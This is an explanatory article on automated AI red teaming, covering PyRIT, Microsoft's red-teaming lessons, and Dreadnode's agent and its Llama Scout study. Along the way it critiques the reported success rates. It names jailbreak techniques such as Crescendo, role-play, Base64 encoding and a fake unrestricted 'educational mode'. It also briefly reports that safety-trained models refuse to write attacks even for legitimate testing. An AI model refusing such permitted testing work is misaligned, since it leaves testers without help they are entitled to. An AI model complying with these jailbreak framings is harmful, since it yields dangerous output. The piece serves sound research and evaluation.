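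But the PyRIT paper also contains an example of why people need to check the results. In a trial on Gandalf, the password game, PyRIT used GPT-4o as the attacker and beat the first four of ten levels. The paper gives the level 1 password as "COCOLOCO", but in one of the published conversations Gandalf reveals "COLOLOCO" and the scorer marks it as correct. This could be a typing error in the paper. But at level 2, the scorer accepted a list of the password's letters as the password. Neither reply would have won the game, though both were useful leaks.

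Automation, like a safety benchmark, is also limited to harms that somebody has thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a scam to illustrate their lesson that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. The testers persuaded a language model to act as a scammer and gave it advice on persuasion. They then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could talk a victim into something risky. A benchmark for the model alone would not have covered that combination. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, similarly recommends automated attacks for breadth and human adversaries for depth.

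### Why people are still needed

Bullwinkel and colleagues call the human element of red teaming "crucial" and give three reasons.

- **Expertise.** A language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on specialist subjects such as medicine. The team based this on models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better judges.
- **Cultural knowledge.** What counts as harmful differs between languages and places.
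- **Emotional intelligence.** In one case, the testers played users in distress, including some who talked about harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. A reply can contain no forbidden content and still make such a person feel worse.

The team also learned that harms such as bias are widespread but difficult to measure. They asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. It would be a failure if nearly every picture showed a male boss and a female secretary, though a single such picture would not be. Even though software can count the pictures, people have to decide what mix would be acceptable.

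These examples make a good case for human judgement, but the red team did not have people and software assess the same replies to see which made more mistakes.

In the best test of cultural knowledge, fluent speakers found little that English testing would have missed. Haider and colleagues had them attack Phi-3.5-MoE by hand in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, with English as the baseline, and found no significant difference in harmful content between the languages. Role-play in culturally specific Chinese and Dutch settings did produce harmful content, but the model produced similar content in English. All four languages have plenty of training data, though, and the paper warns that safety training in English may carry over less well to others.

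Microsoft has since sought more of this expertise outside the company, saying that no internal team has all the knowledge it needs. On 27 July 2026 Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, announced the External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft has given unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents. It is also building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and technical fields who can join its red teaming. OpenAI has used external testers since 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

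The alliance addresses a real gap, because research cited in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* shows that most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal and ethical questions. But the announcement gives no examples of failures that outsiders found and Microsoft's team had missed. The university labs are free to study other things, so any effect on Microsoft's products will probably come mostly from the network of specialists.

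### Security work without an end point

The last of the eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that developers should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it, and recommend break-fix cycles as one way to do so. Microsoft's own models support the lesson. Phi-4 came after several rounds of work on Phi-3, but the *Phi-4 Technical Report* says the red team still found several risky behaviours in two weeks.

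## From toolkits to red teaming agents (2025 to 2026)

In April 2025 Microsoft built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent, a product for its cloud customers. It launched as a public preview in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developing AI applications. According to Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025), a scan has three stages. A language model that Microsoft fine-tuned for the purpose writes hostile prompts, which can be disguised with techniques from PyRIT. Automated evaluators then judge each reply to calculate an attack success rate. The user gets a scorecard that breaks down the results by risk category and attack difficulty.

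The preview used single-turn attacks to scan for harmful output. Although it was called an agent, it relied on the user to choose the attacks. The user wrote a few lines of Python and selected easy, moderate or difficult attacks, or named particular PyRIT techniques, such as reversing the characters in a prompt. The main convenience was that Microsoft supplied the attacker model and the scorer, which PyRIT's users have to arrange for themselves. Microsoft still recommended that human experts analyse the results.

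The announcement gives no date for a finished release and does not credit Dheekonda with any part in the product. His only documented connection to it is the code he wrote for PyRIT.

*Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that frameworks like PyRIT can't help users decide what to test. Dheekonda's answer is that operators would have more time for that decision if they spent less time on code.

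### Dheekonda's case for an agent

In May 2026 Dheekonda argued that toolkits like the ones he had helped to build leave too much work to the operator. He told Help Net Security that much of the job becomes a "brute-force engineering exercise" of configuring libraries. Dheekonda and colleagues added that the problem gets worse as researchers publish more techniques. Their own catalogue had more than 45 attacks and 450 transforms, Dreadnode's name for converters. That makes over 20,000 possible pairs of one attack and one transform, and stacking transforms adds more combinations. Many of the pairs make no sense, and someone has to know which ones do.

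Dheekonda and colleagues would leave those choices, and the coding, to an agent that takes instructions in plain language. They present this interface, rather than the catalogue of attacks and transforms, as the main advance. Most of the attacks were already published, and some of the transforms come from PyRIT.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on configuration taking up most of an operator's time, and they offer no measurements of that.

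### How the agent works

1. **The operator sets a goal.** For example, the operator might ask whether a certain model will write malware.
2. **The agent writes a script.** It picks an attack, any transforms and a scorer, then assembles them into a Python program that the operator can inspect and run again.
3. **The script attacks the target.** It runs the same kind of loop as PyRIT did against Gandalf: propose a prompt, get a reply, score it and refine the prompt. The scorer, here called the judge, is a model that gives each reply a score from 0 to 1.
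4. **The platform sorts the results.** It turns them into "findings", each with a severity rating, the prompt and reply as evidence, and labels from published security standards.
5. **The operator follows up.** An instruction such as "now try Crescendo" is enough, because the agent remembers the target and the goal.

The loop also works for classifiers, with altered images in place of prompts. Dreadnode's catalogue includes HopSkipJump and SimBA, so one program covers both the attacks that used to require Counterfit and those that require PyRIT. The agent adds to this by choosing the attack and writing the script.

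Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* warns that the judge model can invent things or overrate a reply, for example by counting an answer full of safety warnings as a complete jailbreak. It can also underrate a dangerous reply. An operator can change a finding's classification and severity and record the reason. The platform then recalculates all the totals.

It is less clear how much the agent spares people from learning the techniques. The sample instruction in the paper names the target, the attack (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) and the number of rounds, so anyone who can write it already knows a good deal about red teaming. The agent can recommend an attack, such as Crescendo for a model that resists single messages, but Dheekonda and colleagues did not test whether its recommendations are good.

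### The Llama Scout study

The evidence for the agent is a single case study. Dheekonda and colleagues used it to attack Llama Scout, an open model that Meta had released in April 2025. They gave it 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent used three multi-step attacks: Tree of Attacks with Pruning, Crescendo, and Graph of Attacks with Pruning, a relative of the first. It combined them with five transform settings:

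- telling the model that it is in a special educational mode without the usual restrictions
- wrapping the request in role-play
- adapting it to another language
- encoding it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters
- leaving it unchanged

In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials, or about 11 trials per attack. The operators wrote no code. Running every combination of goal, attack and transform would have taken 1,020 attacks, and the paper does not explain how the agent chose which ones to run.

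One model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, served as both attacker and judge. (Help Net Security calls it Kimi 2.5.) Using one model for both roles is a weakness because the same mistake can affect both. If the model misinterprets a goal, it may steer the target towards the wrong thing and then count that as a success. Rescoring the replies with a different model, or having people label a random sample, would have shown how often this happened. Dheekonda and colleagues don't report doing either, and they don't say how many verdicts their operators changed.

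Kimi was chosen to avoid refusals. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that models with strong safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks involving sensitive subjects, such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons, even for legitimate testing. An agent built on such a model could leave gaps in testing where the potential harm is greatest. In May 2026 Dreadnode was still working on full evaluations for chemical and biological weapons and for child safety.

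The paper also includes some of Llama Scout's harmful replies word for word. Dheekonda said he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing them and that the work was meant for awareness and research. He had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks.

### Where the 85% comes from

The main result is an attack success rate of 85% (573 findings divided by 674 attacks). But 152 of those findings have low severity, with scores between 0.3 and 0.5. The paper also sorts the 674 attacks by outcome, into 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals.

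The full and partial jailbreaks total 421, and so do the findings of medium severity or higher (232 critical, 141 high and 48 medium). The 152 low-severity findings are therefore very probably replies that the platform classed as refusals, perhaps because the model declined but gave some background information. Dheekonda and colleagues do not confirm this inference from the totals. If it is right, the 85% figure includes 152 refusals counted as successful attacks.

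| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| any finding, including low severity | 573 of 674 attacks | 85.0% |
| a full or partial jailbreak | 421 of 674 attacks | 62.5% |
| a full jailbreak | 401 of 674 attacks | 59.5% |
| a full jailbreak, counted by trial | 401 of 7,727 trials | 5.2% |

The last row assumes one successful trial per jailbreak, so the true figure could be higher. It is included because Dreadnode's documentation defines attack success rate as the fraction of trials that achieved the goal, which is not how the paper's 85% was calculated.

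The rates for the individual attacks don't fit either. Dheekonda and colleagues report 100% for Crescendo, 100% for Graph of Attacks and 96% for Tree of Attacks. The overall rate must therefore be between 96% and 100%, however many times the agent used each attack. That means at most 27 of the 674 attacks could have failed, yet the paper lists 253 refusals.

The rates by attack may have a different base, such as the share of goals for which an attack worked at least once. That would raise them, because the agent could try several transforms on each goal. The paper does not explain the difference. It is also inconsistent about the 85% figure, which the introduction attributes to Tree of Attacks and the results table gives for all 674 attacks.

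The rates by transform are easier to reconcile with the total. They run from 75% for Base64 to 100% for role-play and the educational mode, with 80% for requests left unchanged. Llama Scout seems to resist encoded requests better than invented personas, though the same judge produced all of these scores.

A rate of 60% would still be a serious result for Llama Scout. Some of the jailbreaks worked without a transform, including one in which the model wrote a browser extension for stealing passwords. But the study has no baseline of plain requests sent once, so it can't show how much the attacks raised the success rate. It also provides little evidence about newer models.

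### From weeks to hours

The paper's title describes a cut in red teaming time "from weeks to hours". Dheekonda and colleagues timed the Llama Scout run from the first instruction to the finished report, but the figure of weeks is an estimate, because nobody timed a person doing the same job with PyRIT or another toolkit. Microsoft's claim about its Copilot exercise in 2024 has the same gap.

The two sides of the comparison also differ in size. The study used three of the catalogue's 45 attacks and four of its 450 transforms. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that a full assessment takes longer, and that in their own operations it takes days. By their account, then, the time for a full assessment falls from weeks to days.

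Some of that saving comes from sending prompts automatically, which doesn't require an agent. The run averaged 43 trials a minute, but a PyRIT script can also send prompts by the thousand. The agent itself saves time only in choosing attacks, writing scripts and compiling results. This could still be a lot of time, particularly for someone who doesn't program.

Checking the results also takes time, since a person spending two minutes on each of the 573 findings would need 19 hours to read them all. Help Net Security expects the valuable skill to become sorting real risks from scoring errors, and warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security.

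Speed would also matter less if the agent chose its attacks badly. Dheekonda and colleagues concede that they did not compare its choices with those of experts, which they say would take a controlled experiment. Such an experiment could give one group of operators the agent and another a toolkit, with the same target and number of hours. People who don't know which group reported each failure could then check the results.

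### Contest evidence for automation

Dheekonda and colleagues support their case with an earlier Dreadnode study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which reported a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. The study analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, Dreadnode's contest site. Its 30 challenges mostly involve getting a language model to reveal a secret or misuse a tool.

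These percentages measure how often users who tried a challenge eventually solved it, however many attempts they made. Only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so persistence may explain much of automation's advantage.

In one automated session, a program attacked a chatbot connected to a database with a forbidden table. It varied its database commands and their wording through 613 failed attempts, then got the table's contents on the 614th. A person would probably have given up long before that. On another challenge, a user working by hand got the secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a riddle game.

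People who solved a challenge by hand were usually quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, though the medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. They note that the comparison is skewed because people don't bother to automate a challenge that takes five minutes by hand.

The gap in success rates has a similar problem, because users who can write an attack program are probably more skilled and committed than those who can't, and the figures don't adjust for this. Mulla and colleagues also began by labelling every session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who quit after three prompts would normally count as a manual failure.

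Comparing users on the same challenge controls for difficulty, but not for skill. On the deeptweak challenge, nine of the 16 users who automated succeeded, compared with none of the 17 who worked by hand. On extractor, the most popular challenge, manual users succeeded slightly more often, at 33% against 27%. Automation probably helps a great deal on some tasks, but the overall gap of 22 percentage points is not a reliable estimate of how much it helps.

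Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated search. In their data, however, users who mixed the two on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Users may have switched methods because they were stuck, so this doesn't refute the recommendation.

The contest is also weak evidence for using an agent specifically. The site gave users sample Python code for automating attacks, so much of the automation was probably the hand-written kind that Dreadnode's agent is meant to replace. AIRTBench, a 2025 Dreadnode benchmark in which AI models attack the targets themselves, is more relevant. Dheekonda and colleagues report that the best model solved 61% of its 70 challenges. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is probably higher today.

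But a contest challenge comes with a goal and a reliable way to check the answer. Red teamers often have neither, and the contest results don't measure how well software can decide what to look for.

### What happens to human expertise

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) worry about how automation could affect red teamers. They want it to protect red teamers' skill, their control over the work, and their ability to adapt to a particular product or community. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft Research.

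They base their argument on a comparison with content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from social media. Platforms automated it to handle more posts at lower cost. In their account, the moderators who remained had to work faster without more support, and many left or sued. Automated filters flagged harmless posts, which added to the moderators' workload. The filters also missed context, deleting pictures of breastfeeding and failing to catch hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

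Zhang and colleagues suggest using automation to generate variations on prompts that experts have written, to introduce new staff to disturbing material gradually, and to make distressing images less realistic for reviewers.

The essay offers an analogy and no data on red teamers, so it can't show that the same thing will happen to them. But the Llama Scout study lends some support to the concern about false flags. If the inference about the 152 low-severity findings is right, more than a quarter of the findings a reviewer would see were refusals.

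Dheekonda's position is closer to theirs than the paper's title suggests. He and his co-authors write that the agent changes where people apply their judgement rather than replacing it. The operator decides what to probe, what the findings mean and how much risk is acceptable. He told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform the agent at long and subtle reasoning, context-dependent social engineering, new exploit chains and new kinds of target. This is consistent with the 2025 paper on red teaming 100 products.

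That answers the concern about control fairly well, since the operator can redirect the agent and overrule the judge, but it does less to answer the concern about skill. Today's experts learned which attacks work partly by building and running them, and an operator who has only ever instructed an agent may be worse at noticing a false finding. But much of the knowledge the agent replaces is how to configure a particular library, which would be a small loss. Neither side has evidence on how red teamers learn.

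Dheekonda acknowledges that making testing easier also makes attacks easier, because work that once required scripting skills now takes less effort. But he argues that the techniques are already public, and that the greater risk is that organisations fail to test their systems before attackers do.

### CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Dreadnode

The agent paper's three authors and the contest study's seven all worked at Dreadnode. Using the agent requires access to the company's platform, so Dreadnode benefits if readers accept the case for automation. This is a good reason to want outside tests, particularly of the 85% figure and the time saved.

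Dreadnode kept adding to its catalogue after the paper came out. Its *AI Red Teaming* lists more than 100 attacks, 600 transforms and 140 scorers. Some of the attacks use a model's weights. Many of the techniques are variations on one another, so the size of the catalogue is a poor guide to how many failures they will find.

In early November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced that it had signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode. CrowdStrike did not disclose the price, but Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that put it at $95 million. CrowdStrike is also buying Fiddler AI, which monitors AI agents in use, for a reported $400 million.

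CrowdStrike plans to add Dreadnode's technology to Falcon Guardian, a product that finds the AI agents running in a company and checks them against security standards. Deutscher (2026) explains in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* that Guardian will use the weaknesses Dreadnode finds to recommend improvements. CrowdStrike expected to complete the purchase in the last quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ends in January 2027. No news outlet had reported by early December 2026 that the deal had closed.
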